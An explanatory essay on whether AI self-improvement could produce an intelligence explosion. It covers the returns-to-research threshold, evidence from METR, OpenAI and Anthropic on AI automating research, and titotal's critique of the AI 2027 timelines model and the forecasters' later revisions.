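| How much would computing power matter? | A great deal | Much less than better algorithms | Hanson. Progress since 2012 had relied on huge increases in it. |

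The reader concluded that Hanson had done slightly better overall, and credited his policy of using concepts that had already proved useful. Others objected to almost every part of this conclusion. On sharing between models, some pointed out that companies usually train a new model from scratch. Researchers can sometimes combine two neural networks by averaging their internal settings, but generally only if both started from the same partly trained version. Defenders of the conclusion replied that people routinely train one model on another's output, or attach a model that handles images to one that handles text.

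The evidence on computing power seems to favor Hanson more clearly. Yudkowsky had guessed in 2008 that a mind about as capable as a person's could run on an ordinary desktop computer of that year, or perhaps even of 1996. Hanson wrote in 2011 that most successes in AI came when hardware got cheap enough to run old methods "more vigorously", which describes the following decade well. Yudkowsky's guess could still be right, since he was talking about what the best possible program could do. One objector also argued that researchers in 2008 would have gained more from a copy of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer than from a shipment of modern chips. But anyone who had relied on Yudkowsky to predict how companies would build AI would have badly underestimated the hardware they would use.

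Neither man foresaw large language models, which developers make by training a single general-purpose network, at great expense, on a large share of what people have written. Hanson was right that accumulated human knowledge would matter, but he expected it to come from programmers entering it by hand or from brain scans. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that absorbed knowledge from the internet by itself, but he thought building one would take a few deep insights and little hardware. In their debate at Jane Street, they treated design and knowledge as rival explanations of intelligence. In large language models, a fairly simple design works well because it can absorb so much knowledge.

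Each side can therefore claim the same evidence. In 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any human without studying human games. Yudkowsky said this supported his low opinion of accumulated human skill. Hanson considered it very weak evidence, because he had always allowed that a specialised program might progress quickly without such knowledge. Yudkowsky later said that models like GPT-3 also supported his view, since they were simpler in design and handled a wider range of subjects than even he had argued for. The reader who scored the debate could not find a clear prediction of this in the text.

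The scorers had particular trouble with whether AI would advance through a few deep insights or many small improvements. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, attributed the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-4 to hundreds of small changes, which sounds like Hanson's view. Another observer saw mainly the same idea in both models, with much more computing power behind GPT-4. Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about insights for years without agreeing on how to count them.

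## The dispute over the strength of the self-improvement loop

Economists measure how much research an industry needs for each improvement in its products, rather than trying to count insights. People who argue about an intelligence explosion have adopted this method. They mainly ask whether AI research gets harder more quickly than AI gets better at doing it.

### The threshold

Eth and Davidson explain the idea with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to halve the computing power it needs, so after two months the same chips can run two copies. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two copies finish them in a month and a half. If every doubling needs 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, each takes three-quarters as long, and infinitely many doublings would take eight months in total. But if the second doubling takes six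 papers and the third eighteen, they take three months and four and a half months, so progress slows even though the number of copies keeps doubling.

The outcome depends on the returns to research, *r*. This is the number of times AI software doubles in quality each time the total research effort ever spent on it doubles. Software has doubled in quality when the same computers can do twice as much useful thinking, either because each copy needs less computing power or because it thinks better. Write *A* for the quality of the software and *R* for the total effort so far. The threshold then follows in four steps:

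1. By the definition of *r*, *A* is proportional to *R*<sup>*r*</sup>.
2. If AI does all the research and the stock of chips stays the same, the effort added each month is proportional to *A*.
3. *R* therefore grows each month by a proportion that varies as *A*/*R*. Since *R* varies as *A*<sup>1/*r*</sup>, that proportion varies as *A*<sup>1 − 1/*r*</sup>.
4. The growth rate of *A* is *r* times the growth rate of *R*, so it also varies as *A*<sup>1 − 1/*r*</sup>.

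As software gets better, its progress speeds up if *r* is above 1, because the exponent is positive, and slows down if *r* is below 1, because the exponent is negative. After the workforce doubles, progress can speed up only if the next doubling needs less than twice as much research as the last.

| *r* | Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Time needed, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a month |
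|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 1.35 times | 53 months |
| 1 | 2 times | The same | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 1.8 times | 0.89 times | 6.3 months |
| 3 | 1.3 times | 0.63 times | 2.7 months |

At an *r* of 1.2, the doublings take 1 month, 0.89 months, 0.79 months and so on, and their total never exceeds about 9.2 months. Taken literally, the formula makes the software infinitely good by then. Eth and Davidson expect physical limits to lower *r* long before that but are very unsure how far away those limits are.

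Progress that is slowing down can for a time outpace progress that is speeding up, if it starts faster. Eth and Davidson calculate that if *r* is 0.7, so that progress slows, and the first doubling takes a month, software would become about thirty times better in a little under a year. If *r* is 1.2, so that progress speeds up, but the first doubling takes six months, the same improvement would take about two years.

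### How quickly research gets harder

The philosopher David Thorstad, who has written one of the most detailed cases against an intelligence explosion, thinks proponents have not given enough evidence for such a strong claim. He argues that many of the examples in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* only describe how AI might improve rapidly, without giving a reason to think it will. He expects diminishing returns, because researchers find the easy ideas first. For example, the computer chip industry needed about 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years or so.

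The number of chip researchers grew eighteenfold, or just over four doublings, while the number of transistors doubled about twenty times over the same period. Transistors therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort, which puts *r* for chips at around 5, well above 1. A runaway is therefore possible even if research gets much harder, provided that the product can do the research.

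Thorstad's better argument is that exponential growth in computing power brought only fairly steady gains in several tasks, as in Yudkowsky's chess example. Princeton's centre for technology policy, CITP, had made a similar point in reply to Good. If a machine's rate of self-improvement rises only with the logarithm of its intelligence, then after a time *T* its intelligence would grow roughly as *T* log *T*, which is barely faster than a straight line.

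The problem with this argument is that it depends on the unit used to measure intelligence. In chess, a lead of 400 rating points corresponds to odds of about ten to one. If a program gains 400 points every few years, its rating rises linearly while its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Both descriptions are correct, but they don't show how good the program would be at designing its successor.

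Eth and Davidson mostly avoid the problem by asking how much less computing power a new program needs to match an old one. They take their estimates of *r* from Epoch AI, which compared these savings with the growing number of researchers in each field:

| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
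| Reinforcement learning, measured by the data it needs | 1.6 |
| Solving logical formulas | 3.5 |

The plausible range of *r* for image recognition runs from 0.8 to 2.4, which is consistent with either a fizzle or an explosion. Preliminary work at Epoch suggested that *r* was at least as high for large language models, which are the most relevant case.

These estimates may be too low because they leave out improvements that let AI do entirely new things. They may also be too high. AI researchers had far more computing power each year as well as more colleagues, and some of the progress attributed to the added researchers probably came from the added chips. A software-only explosion would lack that source of progress because the number of chips stays the same.

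### Whether experiments hold everything up

AI researchers spend much of their time running experiments, which need chips. A million automated researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. This is probably the most serious technical objection to a software-only explosion, because it changes the second step of the derivation.

Suppose that doubling the quality of AI raises research effort by only 41%, because experiments limit what the better researchers can do. Progress then accelerates only if *r* exceeds 2. At an *r* of 1.4, which would produce an explosion without this limit, each doubling needs 64% more research than the last and so takes about 16% longer. If experiments were a hard limit, so that more or better researchers eventually added nothing, no value of *r* would be high enough.

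Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. Training an image recognition program to the same performance took 44 times less computing power in 2019 than in 2012, so a fixed stock of chips could have run far more experiments of that kind. They answer the objection about training time in the same way. Training a new system may take months, but if training becomes more efficient, later runs can be shorter. This is a good reply if small experiments show what will work in large systems. If researchers can only find out by training something close to the largest system they can, they use the savings to make that system larger, and experiments still have to wait for chips.

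More researchers may also get in each other's way. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, predicts in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* that "loss and repetition" will increase as companies assign more agents and computing power to a problem. He expects AI to become central to its own development, but thinks progress will look more linear than exponential in retrospect. Naam argues in a second article that swarms of agents are less effective than many people believe.

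Forethought also published an attempt to put all these uncertainties together, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*. The researchers gave ranges for three quantities and had a computer draw values from them many times:

- how much faster progress would become when AI first took over all the research (2 to 32 times)
- whether it would accelerate after that (a 60% chance)
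- how much more efficient AI could become before reaching its limits (from a million to ten quadrillion times)

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates about a 60% chance of fitting at least three years of progress into one year, and about a 20% chance of fitting in ten. The 60% chance of acceleration is an assumption, so the model gives no reason to change their mind to someone who thinks the need for experiments will prevent acceleration, but it does help locate the disagreement. The paper contrasts its results with the views of Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who doubt that a software explosion would improve algorithms more than tenfold. Forethought's researchers expect at least several tenfold improvements. They also give about a 20% chance to a faster explosion than in the median forecast behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario.

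### Naam's estimate

In September 2026, Naam concluded from "our best current data" that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger even to sustain itself, "let alone run away". The estimate relies on an economic model in which better AI speeds up research, research produces better algorithms, and better algorithms improve the AI again. The strength of the whole loop is the product of the estimated percentage changes at each link. A loop with a strength of 1 just sustains itself, so Naam's estimate puts the current strength at about 0.1 to 0.2.

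According to Smith's summary, Naam had four main reasons for thinking the self-improvement loop was weak. OpenAI's data showed that AI could automate only short pieces of research. Each gain in AI's ability should speed up research by less than the one before. Keeping up the pace would take exponentially more money and computing power. And he saw no sign that AI progress was accelerating.

The loop can be this weak today even if *r* is high enough to produce an explosion later. Suppose people still do most of the research, so that doubling the quality of AI adds only 10% to the total effort. If *r* is 1.2, the loop's strength is about 0.16, and it would have to be about six times as strong to sustain itself. If AI did all the research and experiments did not delay it, the strength would be 1.2. Naam says the question is whether even fully autonomous self-improvement would lead to an explosion,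 and data from a period of partial automation cannot settle that.

The quantities that sceptics plot are also open to objection. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who like Naam think an explosion unlikely, drew a graph showing that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last. But each doubling costs more than the last at every value of *r* in the table above, including those that lead to an explosion. An explosion depends on whether the cost more than doubles each time. A graph can also mislead if its unit is a point on a capability index, because each point on such indices stands for a roughly fixed percentage improvement, so a straight line is already exponential growth. Garicano and Imas also estimated a model, which suggested that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Eth and Davidson agree that they are, but the two pairs disagree about how quickly.

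Two METR researchers wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* with seven other economists. In a note on it, METR (2026), they were more cautious than Naam. They thought the least certain link was how much an improvement in AI speeds up algorithmic progress. They considered several ways that an acceleration might fizzle out, including shortages of data and computing power, and the possibility that AI becomes good at research but not much else. They did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They also described their numerical estimates as very loose.

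Naam wrote that he could be wrong and that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI. Better data arrived less than six weeks later.

### What the companies' figures show

METR's assessment of Anthropic weakened Naam's claim that there was no sign of acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of a public capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The figure that includes other companies' models was lower, at 1.4. METR suggested this might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

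METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the acceleration. This makes the change in software look even larger. If half of the earlier progress came from growing computing power, and that half continued at the same pace, the pace of software progress would have had to triple for the overall pace to double.

But the estimate mostly shows how much research AI is adding, rather than how much harder the next improvement will be, which is what *r* measures. Even if *r* were 0.7, progress would speed up at first, as AI took over human work, and slow down only later. To estimate *r*, METR would have to compare the gains from several successive generations of models with the total human and AI effort that went into each. The evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report may bear on this.

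Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, estimated how much coding agents had increased individual researchers' output. Anthropic had reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of the job, so research output need not have risen eightfold. Kwa found that under several standard economic models, coding agents alone must have at least doubled a researcher's effective output. This assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion. The estimate also measures only research effort, so it does not determine *r*.

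OpenAI's figures come closer to showing what AI still cannot do. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that, on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the company's agents succeeded without help an estimated 46% of the time. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, noted that the results were uneven. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the complex code that runs finished models.

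Both sides can use these numbers. Theo Jaffee, a sceptic whom Smith quotes, points out that AI has not fully automated even the smaller tasks, while a proponent can reply that agents already complete nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks without help. The two sides expect such different things from the same figure because most of the speed-up comes from automating the last few tasks, which may well be the hardest. If AI did 46% of a researcher's work instantly and the person did the rest at the old speed, output would rise by at most 85%. If AI did 90%, output would rise tenfold. The real share is probably below 46%, since OpenAI counted only tasks that researchers had chosen to hand over.

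OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* report (September 2026) contained a similar warning. The company said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But it also said that overall progress would probably not keep up with the growth in code and experiments, because research has many potential bottlenecks.

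METR's tests of publicly available models add another measurement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reported that these capabilities were getting harder to measure. METR tracks the length of software task that AI completes half the time, with length measured by how long skilled people need. Williams notes that this time horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every three to four months since 2024. The doubling time would be expected to shorten if *r* were above 1 and AI did the research. But companies also spent far more on chips and staff in those years, which could have shortened it whatever the value of *r*.

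### Whether AI can do the rest

The threshold applies in full only if AI does all the research. Narayanan, who regards AI as a "normal technology", doubts that this will happen soon, even if AI can do every task that people know how to specify. He expects people to keep doing the work between the tasks, which is hard to write down but still essential. His main evidence comes from software engineering, where many companies now have AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers. These companies release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off. If AI research turns out the same way, human attention will limit it much as a shortage of chips would.

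More than 20 researchers warned in a September 2026 paper from the University of Cambridge that automating AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, lists among them Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. Eric Horvitz, who had chaired AAAI's sceptical panel seventeen years earlier, also signed.

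The researchers relied partly on data from Anthropic, where the share of research and development that AI did with only light human supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. They wrote that by mid-2028, according to some tentative extrapolations, AI would automate projects that take people months. A single company might then be able to run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. The increase at Anthropic is impressive, but people still supervised that work. In the chart that Narayanan discusses, Anthropic put its highest level of automation at 0%.

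The warning was also more qualified than the headlines. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reports that the researchers considered an explosion far from certain. Among the things that could prevent it, they named limited computing power, diminishing returns and slow training runs, which the sceptics also raise as objections. Hinton and the others still thought that governments should prepare, by requiring companies to report incidents and by developing ways to pause some kinds of AI work.

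At the start of 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he wrote that AI might match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or even a couple of months, and reach superintelligence by 2030. His main argument is that AI improved extremely quickly at mathematics because it could practise on problems whose answers a computer can check. He thinks AI research also offers such problems.

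Patel answered several of his readers' objections later that month. One reader, who used AI at work every day, saw nothing like the progress he described. Patel agreed that AI was still worse than people at almost everything. He pointed out that GPT-6 could solve a famous mathematical problem but could not do his video editor's job. Still, he thought AI could be good at AI research without being good at everything. He expects automated researchers to make as much progress in a single year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6, which took about six years, and he expects the resulting systems to be much more generally capable.

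Cindy Wu objected that choosing what to measure is most of the work. An AI can raise its score on a bad measure without getting better at what people care about. Patel answered that some good measures already exist. Developers can test how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how quickly it masters a new video game, or whether a model trained only on old writings can rediscover general relativity. Tests like these give AI research more feedback than most sciences get. But nobody has shown that an AI that did well on all of them would also be good at, say, running a company.

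Wu also complained that Patel had assumed AI would solve the problem of finding good training data. Patel had paid for research on this, which used perhaps tens of thousands of dollars of computing time. Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared the data and model designs that developers used between 2019 and 2026 and found that better data explained more of the improvement in basic training than better model designs did. Most of the gains in data came from better filtering and from text generated by AI. Machine learning researchers do this work without being experts in the subjects the text covers, so Patel sees no reason why AI could not do it. His answer is good for subjects that people have written about extensively, but weaker for skills that people learn mainly by practice and rarely record.

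Patel mostly addresses whether AI can take over the research, and says much less about how fast the research will get harder. His comparison with mathematics may even weaken his case on the second question, because he attributes much of AI's success to "unlocking a ton of low-hanging fruit". A field that progresses this way could advance very quickly for a year and then slow down.

### Speed, scale and whether the dispute matters

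Few of the sceptics who argue about these numbers deny that AI is becoming much more capable. Naam expects "incredibly rapid AI progress" by the standards of nearly any other technology, and Lambert expects momentous changes within a few years. Williams concludes that the best sceptical arguments show, at most, that self-improvement may be slower than proponents think, superintelligence weaker and more uneven, and the effects on society more gradual. He thinks proponents are right about the direction of change, and that sceptics without a decisive argument must accept that proponents could also be right about its speed and scale.

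Williams finds that responsible sceptics agree about the direction partly because he defines a responsible sceptic as someone who accepts that AI is progressing rapidly and that machines could in principle do whatever people can. Patel's reader who saw no such progress at work would not qualify. The remaining disagreement is also larger than "speed and scale" suggests, since progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below. Even so, Williams has identified a real change. Thorstad and Princeton CITP asked whether there was any good reason to expect an explosion, while Naam, Erdil and Barnett argue about how strong the loop is or how long it would last.

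Smith is agnostic about whether an intelligence explosion will happen, and he wonders whether the question matters much. He argues that AI is already superhuman in many respects and will probably soon be strongly superhuman in most or all of them, so the AI of 2040 will look "godlike" with or without an explosion. He suspects that people who worry about AI safety are having the wrong discussion when they focus on preventing one.

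The arithmetic supports Smith up to a point. If AI takes over the research and the first doubling takes a month, software becomes a thousand times better in about six months at an *r* of 1.2 and in about four and a half years at 0.7. Someone who fears what such a system could do has reason to worry in either case, and showing that *r* is low would not show that AI will be safe. But the extra four years matter to anyone trying to prepare. A safety law that took two years to pass would take effect about two and a half years before the thousandfold improvement if *r* were 0.7, but a year and a half after it if *r* were 1.2.

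## What a critic's review did to the AI 2027 model

The best-known attempt to predict when an intelligence explosion might begin is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. It describes month by month how AI might take over AI research and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027, and it has two endings, a "race" that goes badly and a more hopeful "slowdown". Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, Alexander writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, and their co-author Eli Lifland is an experienced forecaster. Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, counted almost a million visitors to its website within weeks.

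Most of the AI 2027 team expected events to move more slowly than in the scenario. Kokotajlo considered 2027 the single most likely year, but he put enough probability on later years that his median was 2028. Other members' medians were as late as the early 2030s. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested reading the story as "what an 80th percentile fast scenario looks like", meaning that about four-fifths of the futures the team considered plausible would be slower.

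### How the model produced a date

Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic built the timelines model behind the scenario. It forecasts when a leading company will have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any programming task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two versions works like this:

1. Start from METR's time horizon, but use the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time instead of half the time. In early 2025 this was about 15 minutes.
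2. Decide how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic chose a month and a half of human work, and Lifland chose ten years.
3. Extend the trend until it reaches that length. The first doubling takes about four and a half months. In 45% of runs every later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, which makes growth faster than exponential. Most of the other runs keep the doubling time constant.
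4. Add a few months for the company to make the AI fast and cheap enough.
5. Shorten the wait to allow for AI speeding up research along the way. Lifland's central estimates were 1.1 times the normal pace at the start and 8.5 times once the superhuman coder arrives.

A computer repeats this calculation many times, drawing values from ranges the forecasters chose. With Lifland's ranges, the median date was August 2027. The more elaborate version started from a forecast of when AI would master a benchmark called RE-Bench, then added time for several further gaps. Its median was December 2028. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he suspected that both versions left out causes of delay.

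### A curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a review of the model that was almost as long as the model's documentation. Titotal had planned to ignore *AI 2027* and wait for its predictions to fail, but *AI 2027* kept spreading. Lifland checked a draft of the review for factual errors.

The review mainly criticized the faster-than-exponential curve. If the first doubling takes five months and each one after it takes 10% less time, the doublings take 5, 4.5, 4.05 months and so on. Like the shrinking doublings in the economists' models, they add up to a finite total, so the time horizon becomes infinite after 5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 50 months.

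The starting horizon does not appear in that sum, so an AI that could only do tasks lasting 15 nanoseconds would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one that could do 15-minute tasks. The first AI would spend almost 49 of the 50 months on the roughly 36 doublings from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes, then go from 15 minutes to infinity in just over a month. When a Reddit user put 15 nanoseconds into the real code, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

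AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, published that December, answers the nanosecond example well. The group expects doublings to get easier because AI is becoming more capable, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. If a doubling takes five months at a horizon of 15 minutes, the doubling 36 steps earlier would have taken more than eighteen years.

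But the date still depends heavily on the 10% figure, which Lifland and Jurkovic had chosen without giving a range. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after 100 months instead of 50, and if each takes 15% less, it becomes infinite after 33 months.

The AI Futures Project uses "infinite horizon", an idea titotal thought absurd, to mean only that an AI can do every task people can do, however long the task would take them. METR had made the same point. If such an AI is possible, the horizon must eventually grow faster than exponentially. This is a strong argument that the curve bends upward somewhere, but it does not show that the bend starts at 15 minutes. Lifland later used his own experience of programming to estimate how much easier longer tasks become, without first working out what his answers implied for the curve. They implied that each doubling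 gets about 7% easier between hours and weeks and about 30% easier between weeks and years. By these estimates, the model's curve was too steep for short tasks and not steep enough for long ones.

### Reasons, code and graphs

Some of the other reasons for the curve were weaker. Lifland and Jurkovic had argued that growth was probably accelerating because companies now released models sooner after training them. titotal pointed out that the shorter delay counts against acceleration, because it makes progress look faster on a graph of release dates than it was. If a company used to wait seven months and now waits one, its releases come closer together than its actual advances did. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

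Lifland and Jurkovic had also pointed to the faster doubling of time horizons since 2024. titotal replied that there were few data points and that the change could be a one-off gain from a new kind of training. The AI Futures Project accepted that this was weak evidence. But after reconsidering the theoretical arguments, its forecasters decided they should have given faster-than-exponential growth more than a 45% chance. As with Hanson's pressure on Yudkowsky, criticism led them to give better reasons for a position they then held more firmly.

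The most consequential mistake was in the code for how much AI speeds up research. The code calculated that AI would make research about 3.1 times as fast at the halfway point to a superhuman coder. titotal applied the same formula to earlier dates and found that it put research in 2022 at about 0.6 times the normal pace, which makes no sense because 1 was supposed to be the pace without AI's help. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the part of the speed-up above 1, which gives about 1.9 at the halfway point. Fixing the mistake made the median date nine months later.

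titotal also found that the documentation showed a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, whereas the code used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves. The fitted curve gave an 80% chance that AI would master the benchmark between early 2026 and early 2027. Lifland's range in the code ran from September 2025 to January 2031. At first titotal accused the authors of leaving these dates out of the documentation, then found them in a table and apologised. The authors clarified the text, agreed that the step served little purpose, and dropped it from their next model.

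A graph on the *AI 2027* website caused more trouble. It showed a smooth curve passing through METR's data and rising steeply in 2027, and Alexander and Kokotajlo had shared versions of it as new AI models seemed to confirm it. The timelines model had not produced this curve. The curve assumed that each doubling was 15% easier than the last, while the model assumed 10%. Lifland compared the curve with actual runs of the model and agreed that it was unrepresentative. The authors apologised, and later found another error in the curve themselves. They also pointed out that the actual model had predicted slower progress in 2025, so the new results would have looked like even better support for it.

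The review ended with six curves that someone could defend as fitting METR's data if they had a plausible reason to ignore some of the points. The dates show when each curve would reach the time horizon that Jurkovic or Lifland required for a superhuman coder.

| What the curve assumes | Jurkovic's threshold | Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
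| The *AI 2027* curve, with research speeding up | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The faster trend since 2024 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth accelerates gently | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress levels off | Never | Never |

titotal did not endorse any of them. With only eleven data points, the choice of curve mattered more than the data. The AI Futures Project liked this part of the review and wrote that it would have been at home on its own blog.

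### What the authors conceded

The AI Futures Project had offered money for corrections, and it paid the physicist titotal $500. In a comment under the review, Lifland and Kokotajlo thanked titotal but wrote that the criticisms were not strong enough to move their overall median much or to overturn their main conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. Lifland later crossed out the part about the median. He now thought it plausible that changes resulting from the review would "move our median significantly".

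Another critic, Peter Johnson, also received $500. The AI Futures Project calculated that fixing everything he and titotal had found, and adding a few small improvements of its own, delayed the simpler version's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The AI Futures Project still rejected titotal's description of the model as "bad" and called corrections of this size normal in a young field. That is a fair point, but people could not have learned much about 2027 in particular from a forecast that moved by more than two years when it was checked.

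### Tone, and the use of a flawed model

People argued about the word "bad" in the review's title. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, thanked the physicist titotal for "real engagement" and approved of the decision to share code and show AI 2027's authors a draft. In the comments on a copy of that post on the forum LessWrong, one participant wrote that the title would be a good choice if the goal was to lower the scenario's "status and prestige" instead of helping. Another thought readers should be suspicious of gripping stories, since a story can persuade people whether or not it is true.

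titotal was openly concerned with the forecast's standing as well as its errors. The review objected most to people who treated "shoddy toy models" as rigorous research, attached them to a story, and promoted them on podcasts, because listeners were making life decisions on the strength of them. The authors replied that they had described the scenario as a best guess from the start. They nevertheless added a notice to the model's documentation that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

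They also defended making such models at all. Lifland argued that someone deciding whether to go to law school has to assume something about AI, even if they refuse to put a number on it, because the degree takes years to pay off. If they ignore AI as too speculative, they are in effect assuming that it is far away, and if they avoid major commitments because the future is uncertain, they are in effect assuming that it may be close. He would rather have a flawed model and adjust it by intuition than rely on intuition alone. *The practical value of flawed models* also defended such models, although its author called the review "phenomenal" and had set the probability of the faster-than-exponential curve to roughly zero when trying out the code.

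Readers who sided with titotal answered that a bad model can be worse than no model. One cited the economist Paul Samuelson's forecasts that the Soviet economy would overtake America's and a paper on government debt that politicians used to justify austerity before other researchers found a spreadsheet error in it. Another argued that if forecasters choose both the curve and its parameters by what feels right, they might as well draw the graph by hand. titotal recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. Lifland agreed, but said nobody can make such plans without some idea of how likely different outcomes are.

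The review is a good argument for publishing the model. titotal could run the formula back to 2022 only because AI 2027 had released its code, and a hunch can't be tested that way. This is a reason to write forecasts down in a form that other people can check, though not to trust a forecast before they have checked it.

### Later, then sooner

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts up to January 2026. They used "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all mental work. Their later updates mostly concern milestones that come before AGI, so the rows below are not all comparable.

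| Date of forecast | Event | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | AI can replace a company's programmers | Mid-2028 (before: late 2029) | Earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | AI can replace a company's researchers | End of 2028 | Later than Kokotajlo's |
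| November 2026 | AI can replace a company's researchers | 2027 | 2027 |

Critics can claim credit for part of the two-year shift in Lifland's forecast in July 2025. He attributed the shift to "corrections to our timelines model and downlift". "Downlift" presumably refers to METR's finding that month that AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down. Kokotajlo announced that he had moved his forecast to the end of 2029 after a conversation with another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, and did not mention the review.

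In December 2025 the group replaced the model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) compares the old and new versions with every parameter at Lifland's median, using the faster-than-exponential curve in both. The old one gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder and the new one December 2031, almost five years later. The difference came from four changes:

- **About two years** came from AI speeding up research less before the superhuman coder arrives. The old model had ignored the way research gets harder as it advances, and it had also exaggerated the early speed-ups, partly because of the bug titotal found.
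- **About one year** came from expecting slower growth in computing power and staff.
- **About one year** came from counting the computing power that experiments need.
- **About one year** came from new parameter estimates, including about seven months because AI's time horizon had grown more slowly than expected.

Even if the full nine months from the bug titotal found carried over, they would account for only about 15% of the shift. The seven months from new evidence on time horizons account for slightly less. Most of the rest came from the forecasters rethinking the model, and they wrote that these improvements had changed their views more than new evidence had. Two of the changes, which account for research getting harder and experiments being limited, match objections that sceptics of the self-improvement loop often raise. But the group does not credit a particular critic with either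 change, and says it had not noticed that its old model assumed research would not get harder.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) then moved their dates earlier, explaining in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that programming agents had improved faster than they had expected. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 because of METR's revised measurements and several new models. He was also impressed enough by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to cut the time horizon he thought an automated programmer would need from three years to one. This second change depended on his judgement of the evidence, and someone less impressed by the same model could have left the figure unchanged.

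In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in forecasting from time horizons. It was unclear how long a horizon AI would need to replace programmers, and people disagreed strongly about how much faster than exponentially horizons would grow, which could change the forecast enormously. titotal had pressed them hard on the growth question. They still could not settle it, so they also began to use other measures, such as how much AI speeds up programmers and how quickly AI companies' revenue is growing.

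METR's November report on Anthropic produced the largest jump in the forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI progress at Anthropic was about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, an acceleration five months ahead of the original scenario. All of them now expected AI that could replace a company's researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development. They gave AGI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

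Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs that matched the speed-up, the median date for automated researchers was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The team looked for the reason the model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

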